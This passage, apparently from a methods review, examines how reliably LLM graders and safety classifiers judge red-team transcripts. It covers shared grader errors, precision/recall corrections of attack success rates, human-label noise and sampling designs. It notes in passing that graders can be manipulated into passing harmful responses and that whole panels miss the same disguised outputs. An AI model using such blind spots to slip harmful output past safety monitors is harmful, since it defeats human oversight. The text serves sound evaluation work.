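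Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. All nine graders received the same prompt in each test, so these results don't show how much the shared prompt contributed to their shared mistakes. Asking the graders to reason step by step made them slightly less independent, reducing the effective number to 1.94, and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

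More elaborate ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each grader's error rates from the pattern of votes, without correct answers. It raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the shortfall, but lowered it on MNLI to 70.7%. The method is only reliable if errors are conditionally independent, so an error that graders share can be counted as the correct answer. Giving more weight to accurate graders, with the weights set from the correct answers, added at most 0.2 points. A third method, which also accounted for the correlations, closed about a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

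Human errors are correlated too, but less than the models' errors. Kohli drew ten of the 100 human labels for each item and estimated an effective number of 5.8 for MNLI, 4.8 for SNLI and 4.0 for AlphaNLI. By the formula, these correspond to error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.17, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

The comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the correct answer. If most of the 100 people made the same mistake, it became the "correct" label, and nine models that avoided it would be counted as sharing an error. Some of the models' shared errors are also debatable. On the 51 items that all nine got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the model panel's answer. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the models' effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

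The figure of about two effective graders shouldn't be applied directly to red-teaming. The graders were wrong on about a third of the MNLI items, and Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous ones. A set of transcripts made up mostly of obvious refusals would be easier to grade, and nobody knows whether the remaining errors would be more or less correlated. But the RewardBench result shows that graders can be right more than 90% of the time and still make mistakes on the same items.

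### What a panel can still do

A 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues popularized replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones. As Kohli describes it, their panels of smaller, varied models beat single large judges on six datasets. Kohli's result is consistent with this, because Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge and Kohli compared the panel with the best one. Kohli's nine graders were right on 67.5% of MNLI items on average, and their majority vote was right on 72.0%. A team without human labels doesn't know which grader is best, so a panel that beats the average is still useful.

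Safety graders also disagree a lot, so averaging their verdicts may help. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six graders, including HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5-mini, to 3,738 conversations with one target model. The verdicts of every pair of graders were positively but only moderately correlated. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found even less consistency in verdicts on financial and other regulated advice. When two graders disagree about a transcript and the question has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so they don't share all their errors.

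These are correlations between verdicts, so they provide little evidence about errors on the transcripts where the graders agree. Some of the disagreement in *SHALLOWDEFEND* may also arise because the graders define harm differently.

A panel helps with individual errors and does nothing about shared ones. Suppose 20 of 100 harmful responses are acrostics that every grader misses, and each grader independently misses 20% of the other 80. The expected number of missed responses is:

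| Panel, deciding by majority | Acrostics missed | Others missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grader | 20 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 graders | 20 | 8.3 | 28.3 |
| 9 graders | 20 | 1.6 | 21.6 |

The first two additional graders prevent about eight misses, and the next six prevent about seven. At least 20 misses would remain no matter how many graders were added. *JuryProbe* (2026), which studies fact-checking panels, addresses this limit by checking risky approvals against outside evidence instead of relying on the panel's agreement.

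### Estimating error correlation in an audit

To estimate how many errors its graders share, a team needs human reference labels for a sample of the transcripts. It compares each grader's verdicts with these labels and records 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. The correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, known as the phi coefficient, is:

phi = (share both get wrong − a × b) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

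Here a and b are the two graders' error rates. Suppose grader A is wrong on 20 of 200 labelled transcripts, grader B is wrong on 30, and both are wrong on 12. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about three. Phi is (0.06 − 0.015) / √(0.09 × 0.1275) = 0.42. The team calculates phi for every pair of graders and puts the average into the formula for the effective number.

Without human labels, the team would see only the 26 transcripts on which A and B disagree, and the 12 shared errors would look like correct verdicts. Treating the panel's majority verdict as correct doesn't help, because it counts errors that most graders share as correct. Labels from another LLM have the same weakness if that model shares the graders' errors. Kohli avoided a newer version of RewardBench because GPT-4o and Claude had helped create some of its correct answers.

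Phi is also worth calculating separately for harmful and harmless transcripts. Suppose 10% of transcripts are harmful, and two graders each miss half of these, independently, but never flag a harmless one. Phi is 0.47 over all transcripts, because both graders make all their errors on harmful ones, but zero among the harmful transcripts alone. The overall value shows how much averaging would reduce the error, while the separate values come closer to testing conditional independence.

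Kohli suggests treating results with caution if the effective number of graders is less than half the actual number. Small panels pass this test more easily. At a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 56% of the actual number for three graders, who pass, and 24% for nine, who fail even though they provide more information.

Auditing accurate graders takes a larger sample because there are fewer errors to compare. Kohli's estimate settled with 200 to 300 items, but those graders were wrong on about 32% of items, so 200 items contained about 64 errors per grader. At an error rate of 5%, a team would need about 1,280 transcripts to get as many errors. Oversampling borderline transcripts reduces that number, as long as the team applies the sampling weights when it calculates the shares.

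Mistakes in the human labels make graders' errors look more correlated than they are. If two graders are always right but 5% of the labels are wrong, both graders appear to fail on the same transcripts and phi is 1. The same thing happens with severity scores. Kim and colleagues subtract the human score from each grader's score and correlate the differences. Suppose two graders and one human scorer all make independent errors with a variance of 1. The human's error enters both differences, so their correlation is 0.5 instead of zero. Averaging the independent scores of four people would reduce it to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

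## Checking graders against human labels

Because a noise audit can't detect errors that all the graders share, people also have to read and label some of the transcripts.

A grader's published accuracy can't replace a check against human labels, because red-team transcripts differ from the text developers usually test graders on. Attacks can garble a target's replies, targets differ in writing style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined graders under all three conditions and found that their accuracy often fell almost to chance.

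### Four graders and 6,642 human labels

The researchers ran five kinds of attack, including undisguised requests, against four open models. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier graded the same responses.

For the main test, the researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of attack and target. That left 2,746 responses, on which random guessing would be right half the time. Three of the four graders were right 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B. A different threshold would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama, JailJudge scored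 the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Agreement among the graders was a poor guide to accuracy. On several of the 100 behaviours that the attacks requested, the graders were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

Each grader also did worse where the others failed. The three graders above were right on only 17–30% of the responses that all the others got wrong. The graders may find the same responses hard, but graders that simply flag too much would also produce this result. Suppose each of four graders recognises 90% of harmful responses and only 20% of harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise independent. Each is right on 55% of a balanced set, but on only about 20% of the responses that the other three get wrong, because nearly all of those are harmless. Either way, adding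 a grader of this kind does little to catch the others' mistakes.

The figures describe only responses that StrongREJECT, a fifth automated grader, had already flagged. People labelled only those because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Of the 6,642 responses, people rated 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The preprint swaps these percentages, but the counts fit its statement that each rating from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same total and conclusions.

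A grader can have near-chance accuracy on flagged responses and still have high accuracy overall. Suppose StrongREJECT passes 9,000 of 10,000 responses, all of them obvious refusals, and flags the other 1,000. A second grader that recognises every refusal and guesses on the rest is right 95% of the time. However, an attack success rate counts flagged responses, so the second grader's 95% accuracy wouldn't make its attack success rate reliable. The study also can't show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the responses it passed.

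False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times. One of the five attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and is counted as successful if the grader flags any response. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a target that refuses every time will still be flagged about ten times in 10,000 attempts. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The researchers advise collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

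### Precision and recall

Accuracy combines false alarms, which raise an attack success rate, with misses, which lower it. Two other measures keep them apart:

precision = harmful transcripts flagged / all transcripts flagged

recall = harmful transcripts flagged / all harmful transcripts

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, taking the majority of three human labels as correct. The paper's counts imply that about 270 responses were harmful, a true rate of 45%. The last column of the table, also calculated from those counts, gives the rate that each grader would report:

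| Grader | Precision | Recall | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier rarely misses harmful responses but flags many harmless ones. The three chat models are usually right when they flag a response, but they miss between a third and nearly all of the harmful ones. A team using Qwen2.5-3B would conclude that these targets are almost safe.

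The comparison favours the classifier, because HarmBench's developers built this set to validate it. The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their prompt, so a recall of 0.06 is weak evidence about the strongest current models. Gao also found that every grader could be manipulated into passing responses that were still harmful.

### Correcting a success rate

A team that knows a grader's precision and recall can estimate the true success rate. The harmful transcripts that a grader flags make up a share of the collection equal to the reported rate times precision. The same share equals the true rate times recall, so:

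true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

Suppose a chat model grades transcripts with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, and reports a success rate of 10%. Its correct flags make up 9% of all transcripts and 30% of the harmful ones, so the true rate is 30%. A classifier with a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 would report about 35% for the same transcripts (0.30 × 0.974 / 0.835).

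Gao recommends publishing the raw rate alongside the rate multiplied by precision. For the classifier, the adjusted rate is 29%, which is close to the true rate. For the chat model, the adjustment lowers the rate from 10% to 9%, moving it further from the true rate of 30%. Gao acknowledges that multiplying by precision doesn't correct for low recall.

Precision also changes with the share of harmful transcripts, so a team can't safely apply the precision measured on one collection to another. In Gao's data, the classifier flagged 16% of the harmless responses. With the same error rates and 30% of responses harmful, it would flag 0.30 × 0.974 + 0.70 × 0.16, or about 40% of responses instead of 35%, and its precision would be 0.72. With 5% harmful, its precision would be 0.24.

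A correction that uses specificity, the share of harmless transcripts that a grader passes, avoids this problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two sources of flags:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

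The classifier's specificity is 0.84, so correcting a reported rate of 40.4% for the classifier's errors gives 0.244 / 0.814, or 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula, with recall and specificity estimated from human labels, and adds a confidence interval.

The formula can't reliably correct a weak grader's results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For Qwen2.5-3B the denominator is about 0.053, so a change of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the estimate by about 19 points.

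A reported rate of zero is especially easy to misread. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure in AI agents that handle transactions. It argues that a near-zero rate from such a grader gives no information about the true rate without human labels. If a grader flags none of 1,000 transcripts, the share it would flag in the long run is probably below 0.3%. Up to 1.5% of transcripts could then be harmful if the grader's recall is 0.2, and up to 15% if its recall is 0.02.

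A grader's error rates measured on one target model may also be wrong for another. Song and colleagues compared Llama Guard with human labels and found a kappa of 0.83 on responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 on those from Qwen3 8B. Kappa depends on how common harmful responses are, but percentage agreement also fell, from 93% to 79%.

Correcting a grader's results with error rates measured on a different target can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a grader has a recall of 0.9 on two targets, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses from the first and 20% from the second. If 10% of the second target's responses are harmful, the grader flags 27% of them all. Correcting this with the first target's error rates gives 26%, although the true rate is 10%.

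Because of these uncertainties, a corrected rate should appear next to the raw one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a grader that flags too much. It gives the raw rate as its main result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis. It also reports the violations that software could verify without the grader, which set a minimum for the true rate.

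### Studies that found higher accuracy

Several studies of other graders and tasks report much better results. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept text, images, video and sound. Five LLMs voted on every response, and three people labelled a sample of 500. The vote matched the human majority 94.2% of the time on whether the target had understood the input, 92.8% on whether it had refused and 89.6% on whether the response was harmful, an average of 92.2%. For harm, precision was 0.87, and the other figures imply a recall of about 0.89.

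Pan and colleagues attribute most of the errors about harm to borderline severity or cultural context, and only 5 of 39 disagreements (12.8%) to real mistakes by the LLMs. But an accuracy of 89.6% on 500 responses means about 52 disagreements, so the breakdown seems to leave out about 13.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research group FAR.AI, checked its grading on 600 attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-5.4-mini scored each response on compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an attempt counted as successful only if it passed all three tests. The results agreed with human labels 89.0% of the time. The grading wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones, partly because it required a pass on all three tests.

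An October 2026 audit of the grader WildGuard found the opposite imbalance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used WildGuard to decide whether small language models had refused a request. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses, and WildGuard was right on an estimated 88.0%. They then labelled 400 responses to adversarial prompts. On these, WildGuard's recall for non-refusals was 0.977 but its precision was 0.528, and it counted 54.9% of responses as non-refusals, compared with 29.7% by human labels. Multiplying 54.9% by the precision gives 29.0%, which is close to the human figure because recall is so high.

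The highest agreement comes from *LITMUS* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer. One of its graders compares snapshots of the system with patterns fixed in advance to determine whether a harmful action took place. Its kappa with human labels was 0.960, compared with 0.918 for a second grader that judges what the agent wrote.

| Study | What the grader decided | Cases that people labelled | Accuracy |
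|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Whether a response was harmful | Responses flagged by another grader, then balanced | 51–59% (three graders) |
| Gao | Whether a response carried out a harmful request | HarmBench's validation set | 57–90% |
| Chang and colleagues | Whether the target refused | All types of prompt, weighted | 88.0% |
| Timm and colleagues | Whether an attack succeeded | Two-thirds balanced by the grader's verdict, one-third random | 89.0% |
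| Pan and colleagues | Whether a response was harmful | Proportional sample with no jailbreaks | 89.6% |
| *LITMUS* | Whether a harmful action took place | Complete logs from three agents | 98.0% |

The HarmBench classifier, which appears in the first two rows, was right on 90% of Gao's responses but on only 45–58% of two targets' responses to plain requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

Sampling probably explains much of that gap, because Gao's set was not restricted to responses that another grader had flagged. Sampling also had a large effect for Chang and colleagues, who deliberately filled 40% of their first sample with responses on which WildGuard and Qwen3Guard disagreed. WildGuard's accuracy was 75.8% on that sample and 88.0% after they weighted the sample to represent all responses.

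Agreement with human labels also depends on the task. Omni-SafetyBench contains harmful requests in many formats but no adversarial jailbreaks. In the WildGuard audit, accuracy was 84% on each of the two adversarial prompt sources and 91–94% on the other five. *LITMUS* gives one grader physical evidence to check, which a conversation transcript rarely provides.

The studies also gave their human labellers different rules. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial help with heavy caveats as harmful, even if the information was wrong. Timm and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if it gave specific, actionable guidance. The HarmBench classifier uses a narrower definition of harm than *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so some of its "errors" under that paper's rule may be differences of definition. A team should therefore give its labellers the same definition of harm as its graders.

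### When the labellers disagree

Human labels are also noisy. Kappa between labellers was 0.84 for Pan and colleagues and 0.80 for Timm and colleagues. For Chang and colleagues it was about 0.77 in the two audits and 0.65 in a third set of labels.

Much of the disagreement between Chang's two labellers was level noise. In the third set, they disagreed 152 times about whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and one of them chose "refusal" in 145 of those cases. They settled disagreements by discussion, knowing who had given which label but not seeing WildGuard's verdicts. The final label matched that of the labeller who favoured "refusal" in 214 of 332 disagreements and the other's in 102. If the other labeller had prevailed more often, fewer of WildGuard's flags would have counted as false alarms, so its precision would have been higher.

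Chang and colleagues also recalculated the study's main comparison from each person's labels alone, and the result went in the same direction both times. A red team can do the same with a grader's precision and recall. If these figures vary greatly between labellers, the team needs to define harm more clearly before it tries to improve the grader.

Rechecking only the labels that a grader disagrees with can make the grader look more accurate than it is. Timm and colleagues had people relabel every response on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. This corrects some human mistakes, but it can only turn disagreements into agreements. It misses any mistake that the grader and the first labeller both made. Rechecking a random sample of the agreed labels would show how common these shared mistakes are.

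Even a few human labelling mistakes can distort a grader's measured recall when harm is rare. Suppose 5% of transcripts are harmful, and labellers catch all of them but also wrongly call 2% of the harmless ones harmful. They would then label 6.9% of transcripts harmful. A perfect grader would flag only the true 5%, so its recall would appear to be 72%.

### Sampling unanimous verdicts

Teams tend to have people review the transcripts on which graders disagree. Pan and colleagues, for example, send every 3–2 vote to manual review, which is 11.6% of the votes on harm, and accept the rest. This settles close cases efficiently, but a unanimous vote can also be wrong, since a panel of nine may provide only about as much information as two independent graders.

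The WildGuard audit shows that reviewing only disputed verdicts can miss most of a grader's errors. WildGuard was right on 88.0% of responses and Qwen3Guard on 89.6%. When they disagreed, WildGuard was right about 40% of the time and Qwen3Guard about 60%. These figures imply that the graders disagreed on only about 8% of responses. WildGuard's errors on those responses account for about 5 percentage points of its 12% error rate. The other 7 points, or roughly 60% of its errors, come from responses on which both graders gave the same wrong verdict.

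A team can include such errors by sorting transcripts according to the graders' votes and drawing a random sample from each group. Suppose four graders judge 5,000 transcripts and people label 400 of them:

| Graders' votes | Transcripts | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "harmless" | 4,500 | 250 | 5 | 90 |
| Split | 300 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
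| All "harmful" | 200 | 50 | 45 | 180 |
| Total | 5,000 | 400 | 90 | 390 |

The estimated success rate is 390 / 5,000, or 7.8%. If the team had labelled only the split votes and trusted the others, it would have counted 120 + 200 = 320 harmful transcripts, or 6.4%. It would have missed the 90 harmful transcripts that every grader passed, which are 23% of the 390.

The weights also affect recall. Suppose one grader's flags match the "all harmful" group exactly. It flagged 45 of the 90 harmful transcripts in the labelled set, a recall of 50%, and 180 of 390 in the whole collection, or 46%. The gap can be much larger when passed transcripts greatly outnumber flagged ones. In Timm and colleagues' sample, the attempts from the two more vulnerable targets were split equally between flagged and passed. If the grader passes most attempts in full use, it could miss well over 23.6% of successful attacks.

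Most of the uncertainty comes from the unanimous "harmless" group. Finding 5 harmful transcripts among 250 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65% to 4.6%, or 30 to 210 transcripts in a group of 4,500. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, a team should divide its labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of the labels in that group. Here that means about 300 labels for the unanimous "harmless" group, 70 for the split votes and 30 for the unanimous "harmful" group. The team can estimate the standard deviations from a small first batch of labels.

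Dividing the large group further can reduce the number of labels needed. A one-line refusal is unlikely to contain anything the graders missed, but a long answer that opens with a refusal and then continues deserves more attention. Chang and colleagues put some of these long answers in a separate group when they drew their first sample. Labellers should receive the responses from all groups in one shuffled batch, without the graders' votes.

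A group of transcripts can contain harmful ones even if a sample from it contains none. If people read 300 of the 4,500 transcripts that the graders unanimously labeled "harmless" and find no harm in them, about 1% of the 4,500, or 45 transcripts, could still be harmful.

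## Deciding how many graders to use and what to report

Teams often respond to disagreement by adding graders, but this helps with only some of the problems that an audit or a human check can find:

| Finding | Remedy | What the remedy leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Recalibrate the graders, or use the same one throughout | Any error in the severity the team settles on |
| Pattern noise | Clarify the rubric, or add graders based on different models | Misreadings common to all the graders |
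| Occasion noise | Run each grader several times and combine the verdicts | Each grader's severity and quirks |
| Shared error | Collect human labels, or use a check that doesn't rely on a language model | Mistakes in the labels or the check |

Messing suggests recalibrating or removing a grader whose average is far from the others'. Recalibrating requires human labels, because an audit can't show which grader to adjust. Removing a grader without labels is risky, because the outlier may be the one that follows the rubric most closely, as Claude Haiku perhaps did with regulated advice. Using one fixed grader avoids having to choose which to adjust or remove, and is enough for tracking a target model from month to month, but not for comparing a success rate with a release limit.

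For pattern noise, the team should first read the transcripts on which the graders keep disagreeing. If the graders disagree about fiction because the rubric doesn't mention it, the team has to decide what it means by harm. Adding graders would only average their disagreement without settling that definition. If the rubric is clear and the graders misread different transcripts, a more varied panel will help.

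Repeat runs and a lower temperature reduce only occasion noise. As Kishore points out, lowering the temperature does not reduce differences between models or prompts. If the team changes the rubric or a model, it has to repeat the audit on at least part of the sample.

### Predicting the precision of a new design

The variances from a first audit predict how precise another design would be before anyone pays for it. Each variance shrinks in proportion to the number of things the design averages over. If k graders each score n transcripts r times, the error variance of the overall average is:

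transcript variance / n + level noise / k + pattern noise / (n × k) + occasion noise / (n × k × r)

In the worked example, the four variances were 4.44, 0.83, 0.50 and 0.33. If one grader scores 100 transcripts once, the standard error of the average is 0.94 points. Scoring 200 transcripts reduces it only to 0.93, and running the grader ten times on the original 100 leaves it at 0.94. Adding a second grader reduces it to 0.68, because level noise shrinks only when more graders are added.

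The same method works for the scores of individual texts. Kishore projected how reliably different designs would rank texts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

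Three models run once each do better than one model run five times, and they cost less. Kishore's ratings are simulated, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about real graders.

The figures also depend on whether the team's claim extends beyond the models it used. With four prompts and three models, the figure is 0.93 if the scores are meant to generalise to other acceptable models, but rises to 0.98 if the claim covers only scores from those three.

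### Anand's limit for a single grader

Many red-teaming results compare target models, and Anand shows that such comparisons have a limit that extra test items can't raise. His model describes systems (the models being compared), items and graders. A grader's general severity cancels out when all the systems answer the same items, so the error that remains is:

error variance = system-by-item / items + system-by-grader / graders + three-way / (items × graders) + rerun / (items × graders × runs)

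The three-way term covers a grader's reaction to one system's answer to one item. Reliability is the share of the variation in the systems' average scores that comes from differences between the systems:

reliability = system variance / (system variance + error variance)

With one grader and more and more items, every error term shrinks towards zero except the second, which doesn't depend on the number of items. The reliability of a single grader therefore can't exceed:

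system variance / (system variance + system-by-grader variance)

If the system variance is 4 and the system-by-grader variance is 1, the limit is 4/5, or 0.8. Adding a second grader halves the system-by-grader contribution to 0.5 and raises the limit to 4/4.5, or 0.89.

To find out where the limit lies in practice, Anand combined 14 models with three prompt set-ups to make 42 systems. Nine graders scored their answers from 0 to 5, three times each, on items from three public benchmarks. He also tested a set of items that he had screened for how well they separate systems, with a slightly different group of systems. The table gives the limit for one grader, and the number of graders that would bring reliability to 0.8, a conventional target, with 30 items:

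| Items | Limit, pool of nine | Limit, six current models | Graders for 0.8, pool of nine | Graders for 0.8, six current models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Screened items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

Anand regards the six current models as the realistic pool, because he added the other three only to test how much the choice of graders matters. With the six, only MT-Bench stays below the 0.8 target, by 0.002. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't establish whether one current grader could reach the target there.

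These benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, not safety, so the numbers don't transfer to red-teaming. The formula does, and it can give the smallest difference between two targets that a team could distinguish from grader disagreement:

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

In the MultiBreak comparison of five targets, the two graders' reactions to particular targets had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. At that level, a single grader can't reliably separate two targets whose success rates differ by less than about 30 points, even with unlimited attacks. Four graders would lower the threshold to about 15 points. Both thresholds are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only two graders.

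Extra graders also help little when systems are nearly equal. Anand estimates that one grader would put neighbouring systems in his top ten in the wrong order 45–49% of the time, and that three graders would hardly do better.

### Changing the rubric or the question

Anand's rubric used one overall score from 0 to 5. He also graded MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's prompt, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and includes reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. On the systems, items and graders common to both tests, the single-grader limit rose from 0.623 with his rubric to 0.798 with the benchmark's prompt. The number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3, with no more calls.

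The test changed the prompt, the scale and the reference answers together, so it can't show which of them helped. The reference answers may account for much of the improvement in maths, but red teams rarely have them. A red team could instead tell graders what a harmful response to each request would have to contain, though Anand's results don't show how well that would work.

A second change had a larger effect. Anand had four graders choose between a system's answer and one from GPT-4o-mini, instead of scoring each answer separately. They judged 24 items twice in each order. Averaging the two orders gave a limit of 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one grader would be enough to rank the systems.

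However, when a grader chooses between two answers, their order affects its choice. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the gap was 25 points. The median improvement in the published win rates that Anand collected was only 7.0 points, so a team that always shows one system first could mistake the order effect for progress. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this effect but doubles the number of comparisons.

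Red-teamers could use this method to ask graders which of two targets gave the more harmful reply to the same attack. The answers would rank the targets but wouldn't give an attack success rate or show whether either target meets a release limit. Graders could also agree on a wrong ranking, since they can share a preference, such as the one for apologetic responses.

### What additional calls buy

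Messing's analysis of AILuminate applies the same kind of projection to safety grading. Pattern noise was the largest component of single verdicts, but general severity accounts for more of the variance of the average over all 141 items (43.8%, compared with 16.7% for pattern noise). Rerun noise contributes less than 0.5%.

Messing projected the standard error of the average for 360 designs, including these:

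| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one grader, one run | 1× | Baseline |
| Three prompts, three graders, one run | 9× | 49% lower |
| Five prompts, three graders, eight runs | 120× | A further 5% lower |

The second design needs 1,269 calls and the third needs 16,920. At the price Messing paid, they would cost about 30 cents and $4, so cost is hardly a reason to avoid the larger design for 141 short items. The difference in cost matters more to a team with 100,000 long transcripts.

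Anand also found that running each grader once per item was best at every budget he examined. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, the best design had 30 items and four graders. With 1,080 calls, it had 108 items and ten graders. The audit still needs repeat runs, but afterwards a team that wants only an average can usually run each grader once and save repeat runs for transcripts it has to act on individually.

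Grading more items with a single grader can make a result look more certain than it is. Messing tested this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. He calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one grader and one prompt, then checked how often they contained the average of the full panel of three graders and five prompts. With 100 comparisons the intervals did reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained the panel's average only 78% of the time, because the additional data had narrowed each interval around one grader's average.

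### Why projections miss shared errors

These projections divide grader noise by the number of graders, which assumes that the graders' errors are independent. The first audit estimates those errors from how much the graders disagree, so the calculation leaves out any errors they all share.

Kohli's nine graders show how much this can matter. Let each grader's error have a variance of 1, and let the correlation between any two graders' errors be 0.391, the average that Kohli measured. The errors then have a shared part with a variance of 0.391 and an individual part with a variance of 0.609. The shared part moves all nine scores for a transcript together, so the audit counts it as transcript variance. Only the individual part appears as noise:

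| | One grader | Nine graders | Unlimited graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected error variance | 0.609 | 0.068 | 0 |
| Actual error variance | 1.000 | 0.459 | 0.391 |

When Anand averaged graders in groups of two or three, the system-by-grader variance fell almost exactly as the projection predicted, with a median ratio of 1.01. But this check measures only disagreement among graders, so it can't detect the missing 0.391.

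Shared errors can also lean toward one answer. In Kohli's main test, "contradiction" was the correct answer for 16.5% of the items, but it made up 51% of the wrong answers on items that all nine graders got wrong.

Anand found a similar gap between reliability and accuracy with SummEval, a collection of summaries that human experts had scored. Using nine graders and 50 items instead of one grader and 10 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose much less, from 0.596 to 0.710. The graders identified the experts' three best systems only 23–32% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

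Kishore built such an error into his simulated ratings by making the LLMs reward long answers. The reliability calculations counted part of this preference as real differences between the answers. The panel's scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human scores and passed the usual tests of agreement. The bias appeared only when he subtracted the human scores from the panel's and compared the differences with the length of the answers. A red team could run the same check for apologies, disclaimers or fictional framing.

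Averaging reduces some errors. In Chatbot Arena, Messing's panel of three graders and five prompts matched the human vote on 72.5% of comparisons when it scored the answers separately, compared with 67.0% for a single grader. When the graders chose directly between the answers, the panel's gain was only 1.3 percentage points.

These results favour a small panel. By Kohli's figures, going from three graders to nine adds only about half an effective grader. *RoPoLL* (2026), a study of 13 graders, also found that the gains level off at about three. It predicts a maximum of 1.4 to 2.0 effective graders, but it appears to use correlations between scores, which also count agreement on correct scores, so the true maximum may be higher. A team that can afford nine graders would probably learn more by using three or four based on different models and collecting more human labels.

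### Guidance from the UK, NIST and others

The UK AI Security Institute has published a statistical framework for automated graders. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, recommend analysing the grader and the models it grades together, in one regression. Each question about the grader becomes a term in the model:

| Question | Term in the regression |
|---|---|
| Is one grader harsher than another? | Grader |
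| Does a grader favour its own model's output? | Grader combined with target model |
| Do graders differ over particular cases? | Grader combined with item |
| Does a grader reward long answers? | Length of the answer |
| Do automated graders differ from people? | Type of grader |

With this framework, evaluators compare statistical models with and without a given term and report an interval for each estimate. They can also calculate an interval for Krippendorff's alpha, and the framework can help explain a low value. In one example, alpha was below zero but rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's general severity, so the graders had differed mainly in how harshly they scored overall. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover effects the researchers put in, but not how common those effects are in real graders.

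In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) ask evaluators to state what their accuracy figure describes. "Benchmark accuracy" covers only the questions in the test, while "generalized accuracy" covers the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and NIST notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A red team likewise needs to say whether its success rate describes the attacks it ran or attacks of that kind in general.

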